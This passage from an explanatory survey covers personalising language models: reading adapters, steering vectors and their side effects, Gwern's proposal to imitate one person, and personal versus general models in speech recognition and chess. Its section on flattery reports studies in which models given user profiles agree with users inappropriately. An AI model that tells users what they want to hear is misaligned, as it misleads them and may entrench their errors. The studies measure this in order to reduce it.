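*Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) builds the shared structure in from the start. Every user has the same rank-one pieces in different amounts:

change for user u = z₁b₁a₁ + z₂b₂a₂ + … + zᵣbᵣaᵣ

where each a is a row and each b a column as before, and only the numbers z differ between users. This is like the patterns and codes of personalised regression. If someone worked out what each piece did, they could read any user's numbers as a profile, without starting again for each person. But the pieces may turn out to be no clearer than Ward and colleagues' directions, most of which had no single clear meaning.

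*Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) tested whether 48 statistics of a language adapter's weights could be used to identify the subject area of its training data. The method scored 0.417 on unseen datasets, where chance is 0.20. Allowing for the small number of datasets, the interval ran from 0.194 to 0.639, so the result is compatible with guessing.

### The base model still matters

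Even if we could interpret an adapter perfectly, we could not predict the combined model's behaviour from the adapter alone, because later layers of the base model determine the effect of the adapter's output.

Suppose a neuron in a later layer is active only when its input is above 1, and an adapter adds 0.5 to that input. If the base model supplies 0.2 for one request, the total is 0.7 and the neuron stays inactive. If it supplies 0.7 for another, the total is 1.2 and the neuron becomes active. The adapter makes the same change both times, so we also need to know what the base model supplies to tell whether that change will activate the neuron.

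Swadha and colleagues had this problem with the adapters that inserted a pointless step into the household game. When they translated the weight changes directly into words, the word for the inserted step ranked first, but it also ranked first for an adapter that had never learned the step. They then ran the models, took the differences in activations and subtracted the average difference across three household adapters. The word "inventory" then ranked first for the adapter trained to check its inventory, and 447th and 5,113th for the other two. They chose which layer to report after seeing the results, so the ranking probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Still, running the adapter inside its base model revealed something specific that its weights alone had not.

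Reading the change also leaves out whatever the base model already did. Shenoy and colleagues tested readers on two behaviours that the readers had never been trained to report. The readers described a behaviour in 22 to 26 per cent of answers when fine-tuning added it after the reader's training, but in 8 to 10 per cent when it was already in the base model during that training. If a base model gives bad medical advice to everyone, an accurate description of one user's adapter will not include that.

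None of these studies read a language adapter trained on a real user's data and then checked the reading against facts about that user. Minder, Goel, Shenoy and their colleagues used planted behaviours, Ward and colleagues used mathematical reasoning, and Swadha and colleagues used documents and tasks. Sui and colleagues and *Aplaud* used data from benchmark users, but they studied directions that users share. The weights2weights models were trained on photographs of real people, whose visible features are much easier to check than a writer's tastes.

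A direct test could show each user ten descriptions, one from their own adapter and nine from other people's, and ask which fits best. Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. Users might recognise their own description from its subject matter alone, so the other nine should come from people with similar interests.

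## Steering one person's model

A user who finds an assistant's replies too long wants the operator to shorten them and change nothing else. To do this, the operator needs a way to adjust reply length, see what else changed, and undo the adjustment if necessary.

*From Weights to Activations* (2026) compares fine-tuning, prompting and steering by what each changes. The table below makes the same comparison for one person's model and adds coefficient editing, which is possible in a simple statistical model.

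| Correction | What changes | How soon it works | How to undo it | Effect on other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a coefficient | One number | At once | Restore the old number | None if models are separate; possibly everyone if they share patterns |
| Retrain the adapter | The matrices B and A | After a training run | Reload the old adapter | None while the base model stays frozen |
| Add a steering vector | Activations at one or more layers | At once, when the vector exists | Set its strength to zero | None if the operator adds it only to this user's requests |
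| Change the prompt | The text the model receives | From the next message | Delete the line | None, unless all users share the prompt |

Editing a coefficient has the most predictable effect. If one person's model is sleep = 420 + 20x, where x is hours of exercise, and the operator changes the 20 to 10, the prediction for two hours of exercise falls from 460 minutes to 440, and the prediction for a day without exercise stays the same. The new coefficient may still be wrong, and predictions can get worse if the other coefficients depended on the old one. Edits have wider effects when models share parts. In personalised regression, changing one person's weight on a pattern changes many of that person's coefficients, while changing the pattern itself changes the model of everyone who uses it.

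### Shorter replies through an adapter and through a vector

To shorten replies with an adapter, the operator needs examples. It might take 50 of the user's old questions, pair each with a reply that the user has cut to a comfortable length, and train B and A further on these pairs. The examples should include some requests where the user wants length, such as letters to a landlord, or the adapter may learn to shorten everything. The operator then tests the new adapter on requests left out of training. Going back to the old adapter is easy, but doing so also discards anything else the new one learned in the same run.

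With a steering vector, the operator runs the model on short and long replies to the same questions, computes a direction v from the differences, and adds v while the model writes:

h′ = h + αv

This is the steering formula given earlier, with α replacing γ as the strength and v replacing Δ as the direction. The operator can adjust α without recomputing v. The operator might find that replies average 200 words at α = 0, 120 at α = 1 and 60 at α = 2, and choose α = 1 because some replies at α = 2 leave out the answer.

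A steering vector adds the same amount whatever the request, whereas what an adapter adds depends on its input. Suppose a quick question gives the input x = (2, 0) and a request for a letter gives x = (0, 2). A rank-one adapter with a = (1, 0) and b = (0.5, 0) adds b(a · x), which is (1, 0) for the question and zero for the letter. A steering vector with αv = (1, 0) adds (1, 0) to both, so a vector meant to shorten answers to quick questions may also shorten letters unless the operator turns it off for them. The adapter can learn to treat the two kinds of request differently only if its training examples include both.

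A prompt can state the exception, as in "Keep answers under 100 words, except in letters." This is the obvious thing to try first when the user can put the wish into words. However, the operator has no α to adjust, and the model may not follow the prompt consistently.

### How contrasting examples give a direction

The usual way to compute v is contrastive activation addition. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested it on 36 behaviours of Llama-2-7B-Chat. One was impatience. The model reads an offer of 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week, once with the impatient answer filled in and once with the patient one. Subtracting the second activation from the first gives a difference for that prompt, and the steering vector is the average over many prompts:

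v = average of (activation with the wanted answer − activation with the unwanted answer)

Braun computed each vector from 250 prompts and tested it on 500 others. For the test, Braun compared the model's scores for the two answers with and without steering, and counted how often the vector moved the scores the wrong way.

Suppose, for example, that for three of a user's questions, the differences from long to short replies are (2, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 0). Their average is v = (1, 0). Adding v moves the replies to the first two questions towards short ones. For the third, the short reply lies in the opposite direction, so adding v will probably make the reply longer.

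Braun measures this disagreement with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The three differences have similarities to v of 0.89, 0.89 and −1, which average 0.26. If the third difference had been (2, 0), v would also have been (2, 0) and the average similarity would have been 0.93. Across the 36 behaviours, steering was more reliable when the differences pointed in similar directions and when the wanted and unwanted answers were well separated along v. An operator can calculate both the agreement and the separation from the examples before steering anyone's replies.

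Braun also wrote the training prompts in seven ways. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so a vector that works isn't necessarily the model's own representation of the behaviour. Braun argues that steering is unreliable because one straight direction is too simple to describe some behaviours. The tests used only two-way choices, and scoring those is much easier than judging whether a long reply has kept the important parts.

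*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) examined individual failures, where the target was still not the model's first choice after steering. In the most common kind, which made up 30 to 90 per cent of failures depending on the model family, the activation for that prompt pointed against the steering direction. The paper interprets this as the model not encoding the concept for that prompt. In another 10 to 27 per cent of failures, the model was very sensitive to small disturbances, and steering had almost no effect on the target.

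### Persona vectors, Fints and FleetPilot

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, apply this subtraction to character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a description of the trait in words. It automatically obtains two groups of activations, and the vector is the difference between their averages. A negative α suppresses the trait, which might help reverse an unwanted change in character after fine-tuning. Operators can also monitor the trait by measuring how far a model's activations point along the vector.

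Later researchers made ten such vectors, two for each of the "Big Five" personality dimensions, and found they could combine them. An operator could in principle use the same ten vectors for all its users and store only ten strengths for each person, much like LINEUP's eight-number code. But a person's taste in headlines may not correspond to any named trait.

*Fints* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead computes directions from each user's own history. FleetPilot, a later version of the same system, does this in much the same way. For each past interaction, both keep two directions, one from just after a layer's attention step and the other from the output of its MLP, the part of the layer that processes each word's activation separately. They add each direction back at the point in the layer where it came from.

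Both papers tested 200 users on each of three tasks: writing news headlines, writing abstracts of scientific papers, and choosing the right web function with the right settings. For the writing tasks, the score below is ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the output shares with what the user wrote.

| Method | Headlines (ROUGE-1) | Abstracts (ROUGE-1) | Web functions (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
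| No personal history | 0.143 | 0.350 | 0.602 |
| Five past examples in the prompt | 0.167 | 0.377 | 0.833 |
| Personal adapter (OPPU) | 0.178 | 0.385 | 0.839 |
| Persona vector | 0.171 | 0.395 | 0.812 |
| Fints | 0.182 | 0.399 | 0.852 |
| FleetPilot | 0.182 | 0.399 | 0.857 |

Most of the improvement over using no history comes from putting past examples in the prompt, which the steering methods also do. FleetPilot scores between 0.015 and 0.024 higher than prompting with five examples. It leads the best competing method on each task by less than 0.01, though Du and colleagues report that this lead is statistically significant. On web functions, a single direction taken after attention scored 0.859, slightly higher than the full method.

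FleetPilot's results do not independently support Fints. The two papers share most of their authors, and their writing scores match to four decimal places even though they describe slightly different ways of computing and combining the directions. The users may also be unusual, since *Fints* reports choosing the 200 with the most history.

Steering did relatively well with little data. With about six past records per user, FleetPilot scored 0.392 on abstracts and the OPPU adapter scored 0.376. A persona vector scored 0.391, so most of that advantage did not depend on FleetPilot's more elaborate selection of directions. FleetPilot also beat OPPU on the headline task in each of three later time periods, by 0.004 to 0.022.

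The directions took up less than 1 MB per user, compared with about 18 MB for an adapter in the same experiments. Steering made the model 6 to 16 per cent slower, and neither paper tested whether it also made the model less accurate or less safe on other tasks. Du and colleagues concede that their contrast may capture the topic, length or factual content of the user's history as well as the user's preferences. If someone writes mostly about earthquakes, their direction might therefore make the model mention earthquakes in an unrelated headline.

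### What else a vector changes

A vector that shortens replies might also make the model blunter or less careful about uncertainty. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) steered three models and measured the effects on 67 behaviours. Side effects were widespread and often asymmetric. Strengthening behaviour A could strengthen B, even though strengthening B weakened A.

Overlap between the vectors doesn't easily explain this asymmetry, because A's vector overlaps with B's exactly as much as B's does with A's. Similarity between directions accounted for at most 23 per cent of the side effects. So an operator can't find out what a brevity vector will disturb by comparing it with vectors for bluntness and caution. The paper offers a separate method for forecasting which behaviours will change and in which direction. This could help an operator who has too many personal vectors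 to test each one fully.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning, measuring both the intended effect and damage to language quality, abilities, safety and reliability. On both models it tested, any steering method that had a stronger effect than prompting also had more side effects. Raising the steering strength generally increased both the effect and the side effects. This ranking depends on how the paper combines different kinds of damage into one score. Still, methods with trained interventions tended to do better than those without, which is a reason for caution about persona vectors, Fints and FleetPilot, since none of them trains its directions.

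The result is compatible with FleetPilot's gains, since FleetPilot adds steering to a prompt and its tests did not measure this kind of damage. Guide Labs also found that prompting worked better than steering with named concepts until it trained the model to respond to those concepts.

### Imitating one person who can be asked

Many preferences are harder to put into words than a limit on length. In *Guardian Angels* (2026), Gwern Branwen makes a proposal similar to Raffel's. He wants to train a model on everything one person (the "principal") has written, until it can predict what that person would say and choose. When the model is unsure, it asks the principal and trains on the answer so that it doesn't have to ask again.

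Gwern argues that one person's values are an easier target for a model than everyone's. Companies train a chatbot's personality on many people's ratings, but people disagree about even simple summaries in as many as 35 per cent of cases, so someone has to decide whose preference the chatbot should follow. Whoever trains a model of one person can ask that person instead.

Asking also stops mistakes from accumulating. Suppose a model imitates someone through a task of 100 steps and has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step. A mistake may take it into a situation that its examples never covered, and it may then get every later step wrong. If that happens after the first mistake, it will get about 37 steps wrong on average. If the person corrects it after each mistake, the average falls to one. DAgger, an imitation method that Gwern cites, uses this idea. The learner acts, the expert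 says what they would have done in the situations the learner reached, and the learner trains on those answers. The worst-case number of errors then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square.

Well-chosen questions can also replace a lot of data. Suppose a user's preferred maximum length is somewhere between 0 and 1,024 words. If each question is about the midpoint of the remaining range, ten questions narrow that range to one word. Ten questions about random lengths would leave a range of about 170 words on average.

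Both calculations assume that the person answers consistently and that the model can detect when it needs their input. Gwern would estimate uncertainty by training several copies and seeing where they disagree, but this misses mistakes that all the copies share. The guarantees also concern only how well the model matches the principal, so if the principal is wrong about a medicine, a perfect imitation will be wrong too.

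Gwern wants a person to become 100 times as productive while still answering a few hard questions a day. The model's values need only stay close enough to that person's for one lifetime. Gwern writes, "No one knows how to solve AI alignment in general", and doubts that his models could oversee millions of superintelligent systems.

His models don't have to be small. He expects larger ones to learn more from each example and forget less, and he plans to build a first prototype on an existing model of up to 100 billion parameters. He would eventually update all the weights as the person works, because he expects LoRA adapters to run out of capacity. This at least triples the computation, since the model has to learn from text as well as process it, and he suggests designing for a cost of more than $1,000 a month. His argument doesn't depend on anyone being able to interpret the weights.

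The evidence so far is thin. Gwern is experimenting with about a gigabyte of his own writing, and his test is whether the model can turn a one-sentence topic into an essay he would publish unchanged. He reports no results. He has also founded a company, Guardian Angel Intelligence, to pursue the idea. He acknowledges that correcting a model through training is difficult because models often use a fact less well after training on it than when it is in the prompt. He proposes having the model write paraphrases, questions and comments about each correction and training on those too.

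### When fitting the user means flattering them

A model that learns what a user likes to hear may learn to agree with them. In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment of Large Language Models to Individuals*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) warned that personalised models could reinforce users' biases and make them dependent, and that together these effects could make society more polarised. The researchers had little direct evidence at the time and drew partly on research into social media and recommendation systems.

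Later experiments have measured the first step, whether models agree more when they know about the user. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) compared models' replies in debates with and without personal information about the user. On average across models, the personalised reply was more open to the user's opinion in 70 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. For one model, the figure was 68 to 85 per cent with various kinds of profile but only 46 to 50 per cent with neutral text, so a longer prompt alone did not cause the effect. A profile containing only demographic facts was enough to produce it.

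Being open to an opinion can be reasonable, so a better test is whether the model agrees when it should not. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that putting a matching profile directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models it tested. Without the profile, rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2 to 48 per cent across the models. The profile had a weaker effect when a long conversation separated it from the question. Relevant conversation with no profile raised the rate by about two percentage points.

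*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that personalisation often increases flattery, but not always. Memory profiles did not increase it in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because the model was bad at writing them, and information about the user did not increase it in GPT 5.1.

These studies put personal information in the prompt, so they don't show how much flattery an adapter or a steering vector would cause. An adapter trained on replies the user approved could well cause it too. *From Preference Data to Personalization* suggests withholding the profile when a task calls for correcting the user. An operator could similarly detach an adapter or set α to zero for factual questions. An operator using Gwern's fully retrained model would have to keep an unpersonalised copy for those questions.

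Gwern proposes that the model should copy its user's present ideals and also help the user develop their own. But the text a person has already written mostly records their present views. Kirk and colleagues similarly do not assume that a personalised model will do what its user would endorse on reflection, especially if it learns from behaviour rather than explicit instructions.

### Limits and corrections that apply to everyone

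Kirk and colleagues propose three levels of control, in which no lower level can override a higher one. The law sets the outer limit and rules out, for instance, a model personalised to produce incitement to genocide. Within the law, each company or developer community decides what else to forbid, such as extreme political positions. Users can then choose anything that is still allowed, including style and reading level.

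Shorter replies clearly belong to the user's level. Flattery is harder to place, because one flattered user harms few other people, but millions of flattered users might harm many. Gwern rejects much of the middle level. He accepts that companies may need rules for widely deployed systems, but he wants the principal's own model to be free of them, and to be rude or heretical if the principal is.

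Limits of this kind, like ordinary repairs, work only if the operator can apply them to every model. Suppose the base model recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. With one general model, the operator repairs it once. With adapters, the operator can repair the shared base, but each adapter was trained on the old weights and may behave differently on the new ones. The operator therefore has to test the adapters again and perhaps retrain them. Steering vectors have the same problem because they come from the old model's activations.

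Adding a warning to every user's prompt or a second steering vector to every user's model would be quicker. With the second vector, the activation would be h + αv + βw, where w is the common correction and β its strength. The side effects of w might differ between users because each user's v has already shifted the activation differently. If users keep their models on their own machines, as Raffel would like, the operator can offer them the repair but cannot make them install it.

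## Accuracy in speech recognition and chess: personal models against one general model

An operator has little reason to test and repair thousands of personal models unless they are more accurate than one general model. Researchers have compared the two for years in speech recognition and chess. In both fields, personal models were clearly more accurate at first, but later general models achieved part of the same improvement without being fitted to each individual.

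### Speech: what fifty recordings did in 2021

The usual measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words actually spoken

If someone says "turn on the kitchen lights" and the transcript reads "turn the chicken lights please", one word is wrong, one is missing and one is extra. Three errors for five spoken words give a word error rate of 60 per cent. A transcript with many extra words can have a rate above 100 per cent.

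Google's Project Euphonia collected more than a million recordings from over 1,000 people with speech disorders. In *On-Device Personalization of Automatic Speech Recognition Models for Disordered Speech*, Tomanek, Beaufays and colleagues (2021) used recordings from 100 of these speakers to simulate training on a phone. For each speaker, they took a general recogniser trained on 162,000 hours of typical speech and trained it further on the other speakers' recordings to produce a "seed model". They then trained three layers of the seed model on 50 of the speaker's short commands, five at a time, so that a phone could delete each batch after using it.

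The median word error rates, in per cent, were:

| Speech disorder | Speakers | General model | Seed model | Personal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 48 | 23.2 | 8.4 | 6.5 |
| Moderate | 31 | 41.3 | 18.2 | 12.1 |
| Severe | 21 | 80.4 | 37.5 | 19.0 |
| All | 100 | 33.6 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

Personal models made 71 per cent fewer errors than the general model and 37 per cent fewer than the seed model, which used no data from the speaker. Training on other people's disordered speech therefore produced about three-quarters of the improvement over the general model, and nearly nine-tenths of it for people with mild disorders.

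A person's own recordings were still more useful than other people's. In a separate experiment on servers, which could retrain more layers than a phone, 50 phrases from the speaker lowered the median error rate from 33.6 to 8.8 per cent without a seed model. Starting from the seed model lowered it only slightly further, to 8.0 per cent.

The personal models also did better than the seed model with voice commands. Tomanek and colleagues checked how often Google Assistant would have understood the commands of 20 of the speakers. The median success rate was 40 per cent with the general model, 71 per cent with the seed model and 81 per cent with the personal one. The researchers treat 80 per cent as satisfactory. No speaker reached that level with the general model, two did with the seed model and twelve did with a personal model. One deaf speaker also tried the whole procedure on a real phone.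 It took less than an hour and raised transcript accuracy from 48 to 63 per cent.

### How much a person has to record

Fifty phrases are not enough for everyone. Tobin and Tomanek (2021), in *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition Trained on Small Disordered Speech Datasets*, trained personal models for 195 Euphonia speakers on different amounts of data. For home commands they set a target word error rate of 15 per cent, which corresponds to about 80 per cent success on Google Assistant. The percentages of speakers who reached the target were:

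| Speech disorder | No recordings | 10 phrases | 50 phrases | 250 phrases | All recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 45 | 78 | 93 | 96 | 99 |
| Moderate | 10 | 32 | 60 | 81 | 94 |
| Severe | 10 | 8 | 27 | 47 | 69 |

Another 15 speakers, whose speech the project rated as typical, all reached the target without a personal model. For people with severe disorders, ten phrases did not help, and 250 were enough for fewer than half.

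Fifty phrases contain less than four minutes of audio and 250 contain about 18, but recording them takes much longer because the speaker has to read each prompt and start and stop the recorder. Euphonia participants needed four to seven hours to record 1,500 phrases. Recording is hardest for people who also have motor or cognitive impairments. Everyone in the study had recorded more than 1,000 phrases, so the results may not represent people who tire quickly.

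Conversation was harder to recognise. The general model met a more lenient target of 20 per cent for 29 per cent of speakers, and personal models trained on 250 phrases met it for about 73 per cent. Tobin and Tomanek also recorded 15 people talking freely about topics of their choice. Training on 50 scripted phrases reduced errors in this spontaneous speech by an average of 34 per cent, so the personal models had learned more than the wording of the prompts.

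### One recogniser that also learned disordered speech

In *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech* (December 2024), Tobin, Tomanek and Venugopalan included the Euphonia recordings in the training data of Google's Universal Speech Model, a general recogniser with two billion parameters. They added 1,158 hours from 1,246 people with speech disorders to the model's roughly 100,000 hours of transcribed speech, without labelling these recordings as different. None of the test speakers or test phrases appeared in the added data.

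The addition reduced errors by 33 per cent on prompted phrases from 199 new speakers. The word error rate fell from 10.7 to 7.3 per cent for mild disorders, from 29.5 to 19.6 for moderate ones and from 48.1 to 31.3 for severe ones. Errors fell by 26 per cent on unscripted conversation from 29 people. For typical speakers, error rates on audiobook recordings and on speech in English and 18 other languages did not change.

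However, when Tobin and colleagues sampled disordered speech 100 times more heavily than in their best setting, the error rate for mild disorders rose to 15.1 per cent, worse than with no disordered speech. Recognition of typical speech also got slightly worse. Because everyone shares one set of weights, an operator cannot simply keep sampling more speech from the people the model serves worst.

To compare the new recogniser with personal models, they used 1,134 phrases that both had in their test sets. The personal models came from an older, smaller type of network, so Tobin and colleagues also added the disordered speech to a general model of that type:

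| Network | General model | General model with disordered speech | Personal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older type, 140 million parameters | 38.2 | 26.4 | 11.3 |
| Universal Speech Model, 2 billion parameters | 28.8 | 17.5 | not tested |

By their calculation, the large general model closed 64 per cent of the gap between its starting point and the personal models, but it still made 55 per cent more errors than the personal models. Within the older network, where only the training data differed, adding disordered speech closed 44 per cent of the gap. A larger network explains much of the rest. Personal versions of the large network might also have had an error rate below 11.3 per cent, in which case the remaining gap is wider than the table shows.

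Tobin and colleagues conclude that a general model may be good enough for many people with mild disorders, but that people with severe disorders, or who use demanding medical or technical vocabulary, may still need personal models. The general model also works for people who cannot record anything and so cannot have a personal model.

A newer type of model is not always more accurate. In *Speech Recognition with LLMs Adapted to Disordered Speech Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Nagpal, Venugopalan and colleagues turned a language model with two billion parameters into a speech recogniser by replacing rarely used text symbols with codes for sounds. After training on a mixture of typical and disordered speech, the model had an error rate of 50.4 per cent on the Euphonia test phrases. More training of the same kind on disordered speech alone increased the error rate. Reinforcement learning,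 which rewarded transcripts with fewer errors, lowered it to 41.0 per cent, but raised the rate on typical speech from 17.2 to 20.2 per cent. Nagpal and colleagues say that the model does not outperform existing systems. Its average error rate is higher than the Universal Speech Model's rate for severe disorders alone.

These studies concern people whom general recognisers serve badly. For other people, as Katkov and Liotta warn, a personal addition can make recognition worse.

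### Chess: predicting a player's next move

Chess offers far more data about each person. People play almost 100 million games a month on the website Lichess, and some have played tens of thousands. A model receives a position and gives each legal move a probability. Its move-matching accuracy is the share of positions in which the person played the move that the model gave the highest probability. No model can reach 100 per cent, since the same player may choose different moves in the same position. Researchers usually leave out the first five moves by each player, because players repeat openings from memory. They also leave out hurried moves.

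*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine chess networks that predict the moves humans play rather than the best moves. Each network was trained on a group of players near one rating, from 1100 to 1900, rather than on an individual. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about three-quarters of the time. According to the project's own account, Maia Chess' *maia v1*, every network was tested on about 500,000 positions from each of the nine rating levels, and each predicted moves most accurately near the level it was trained on.

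McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues then made a personal network for each of 400 players (*Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, 2020; final version 2022). For each player, they copied the Maia model for 1900-rated players and trained all its weights on 80 per cent of that player's games. On games left out of training, the personal networks predicted the player's moves correctly 4 to 5 percentage points more often than the best Maia for that player. The researchers had expected little improvement because they thought the differences between individuals would be too faint. The advantage persisted late in the game, where almost every position was new, so the networks had not just memorised openings.

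All 400 had played at least 20,000 games. To find out how much data a personal network needs, McIlroy-Young and colleagues also tried players with fewer:

| Games per player | Maia nearest in rating | Personal network |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

With 1,000 games, the personal network was worse than the shared one, probably because it overfitted. The pooling formulas predict this crossover, but it occurs at an amount of data that few people have. Less than 1 per cent of Lichess players have played 5,000 games.

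The personal networks were also distinctive enough to identify people. Given 100 games by an unknown player, McIlroy-Young and colleagues ran all 400 networks and picked the one with the most correct predictions. That network belonged to the right player 98 per cent of the time. Using only the players' serious mistakes worked slightly better, at 98.9 per cent. A gap of a few percentage points in accuracy is enough to identify a player because it adds up over many moves. If a player makes 4,000 moves in 100 games, a network that is right 55 per cent of the time predicts about 2,200 of them correctly, and one that is right 50 per cent of the time predicts about 2,000. Chance typically shifts each total by only about 32.

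### One network for all ratings

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, replaced the nine Maias with one network. It keeps a short learned list of numbers, called an embedding, for each of 11 rating bands, and these numbers influence which features of the position the network gives weight to. It has 23.3 million parameters, compared with 92 million for the nine Maias together. They tested it on the original Maia test set:

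| Players' ratings | Maia 1100 | Maia 1500 | Maia 1900 | Maia-2 with Maia's training data | Maia-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1600 | 51.5% | 50.8% | 48.5% | 51.5% | 51.7% |
| 1600 to 2000 | 49.1% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 53.5% | 54.2% |
| Over 2000 | 45.9% | 50.8% | 53.2% | 53.2% | 53.9% |
| Average | 48.8% | 51.4% | 51.3% | 52.7% | 53.3% |

Tang and colleagues report that Maia-2 is almost two points more accurate than Maia 1500 applied to every player. But the nine Maia networks are meant to be matched to individual players. The best Maia in each row of the table averages 52.4 per cent, so Maia-2's lead over the matched networks is about 0.8 points. With the same training data, it is about 0.3 points. The unified network, with a quarter of the parameters, was at least as accurate as the specialised ones, but its lead was small.

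Maia-2 did make more consistent predictions across skill levels. As players improve, they should become steadily more likely to find the correct move in a given position. The nine Maia models, trained separately, showed this steady rise in only about 1 per cent of positions, because one model might predict a blunder where the models for the skill levels just above and below it predicted the right move. Maia-2 showed it in about 27 per cent. Anyone who trains models separately can expect such inconsistencies, since nothing in the training links one model to the next.

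### Adapting to a player from 20 games

Maia-2 treats all players in a rating band alike. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) extends it to individuals with a model called Maia4All. The researchers first trained Maia-2 further on players with long records, called prototypes, and gave each prototype its own embedding. This makes the shared network more responsive to differences between individuals. For a new player, a second network finds the prototypes whose play is most similar and averages their embeddings. Training then adjusts that average to the new player's moves while the shared network stays frozen.

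They tested 110 new players on blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes. With about 20 games from each player, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Maia nearest in rating | 51.3% |
| Maia-2, no personal data | 51.5% |
| Maia-2 with a personal embedding | 51.9% |
| The same after training on prototypes | 52.5% |
| Maia4All, starting from similar prototypes | 53.2% |

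Most of the improvement with 20 games came from what the system had learned about other players. With 500 games, Maia4All's accuracy rose to 53.7 per cent. Retraining the whole network for each player reached 54.0 per cent with 500 games, but with 20 games it was slightly less accurate than adjusting the embedding.

Tang and colleagues describe Maia4All as 250 times more data-efficient than the earlier personal networks, because it achieves roughly the same gain with 20 games as they did with 5,000. However, the two gains were measured on different players. Tang and colleagues did not test the earlier method because they used at most about 2,500 games per player, too few for it to work. Maia4All gained about two points over the nearest Maia, less than the gain of more than five points that the earlier method achieved for players with 40,000 games.

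### Maia-3 and the limits of the comparison

The largest recent improvement came from a general model. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduces a transformer that represents each of the 64 squares separately and learns how squares relate to each other, for example along the lines on which a rook moves. The version that predicts human moves, Maia-3, receives the current position, the previous seven positions and the two players' ratings, but nothing that identifies the player.

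On 884,049 blitz positions from 2022, Maia-3 matched 57.1 per cent of moves, compared with 52.0 per cent for Maia-2 and 51.6 per cent for the nearest original Maia. A version of Maia-3 about as large as Maia-2 scored 56.6 per cent, so size does not explain the difference. Part of the difference may come from the earlier positions, which Maia-3 takes as input and Maia-2 does not. These can reveal a plan that the player is carrying out, so the general model gets some information about this particular player without storing anything.

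Maia-3's lead over the nearest Maia, 5.5 points, is larger than the 4 to 5 points that personal training gave the 400 players. It is tempting to conclude that the general model has overtaken the personal ones, but the tests used different games:

| Test games | Nearest Maia | Maia-2 | Personal models | Maia-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players with 20,000 games each | 52.4% | – | 56.4% | – |
| 110 new players, 20 games each | 51.3% | 51.5% | 53.2% | – |
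| Blitz positions from 2022 | 51.6% | 52.0% | – | 57.1% |

Scores can be compared only within a row, and no row includes both Maia-3 and a personal model. A fair test would run both on the same players' games and also fit personal embeddings on top of Maia-3, since a better general model may leave less for personal data to add. Monroe and colleagues designed the rating input so that others could replace it with a representation of one person's style. *Matilda* (2026) calls Maia-3 the most accurate predictor of human moves and adds a style vector for each player to it.

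Separate networks for groups are also still in use. *ChessMimic* fits small networks for each 100-point rating band and reports beating Maia-2 in every band. Its move predictor has nine million parameters, and its accuracy falls between those of the Maia-3 versions with five and 23 million, about as expected for its size. Splitting players by rating therefore gave no obvious advantage over a single network.

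### Whether move accuracy captures a person's style

A model can score higher on accuracy by playing less like the player. If someone opens with the king's pawn in 60 per cent of games and the queen's pawn in 40 per cent, a model that always predicts the king's pawn is right 60 per cent of the time. A model that chooses at random in those proportions plays each opening exactly as often as the player does, but is right only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent of the time.

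Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, make this criticism and propose a different measure. They describe each move by the board before and after it, compress these descriptions onto a flat map, and divide the map into 225 cells. They then compare the share of a player's moves in each cell, P, with the share of the model's moves, Q, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

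JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

M is the average of P and Q, and KL(P, M) is the sum over all cells of P × log₂(P/M). The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the player and the model never use the same cell. If a player's moves fall equally in two cells and all the model's moves fall in one of them, the divergence is about 0.31.

They tested 16 chess champions, including Fischer and Kasparov. For each one, they added a personal embedding to Maia-2 and kept the rest of the network frozen. They also tried combining this with a search, in which the system explores possible continuations before it chooses a move. The averages were:

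| Model | Move accuracy | Divergence from the player |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 | 45.0% | 0.159 |
| With a personal embedding | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| With a personal embedding and search | 26.3% | 0.101 |

The search almost halved the accuracy but improved the new measure. Sogliuzzo and colleagues take this as evidence that accuracy doesn't measure style. They add that the search may just spread the model's moves more evenly over the map, which would lower the divergence without making the model any more like the champion.

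There are other reasons to doubt that the version with search imitates the champions well. The divergence between two sets of games by the same champion was never above 0.069, and between different champions it was never below 0.101. The model with search had an average divergence of 0.101 from its champion, so it was about as far from its champion as the two most similar champions were from each other. The measure also pools moves from the whole test set, so a model that attacked when the player would defend, and vice versa, could still have a low divergence.

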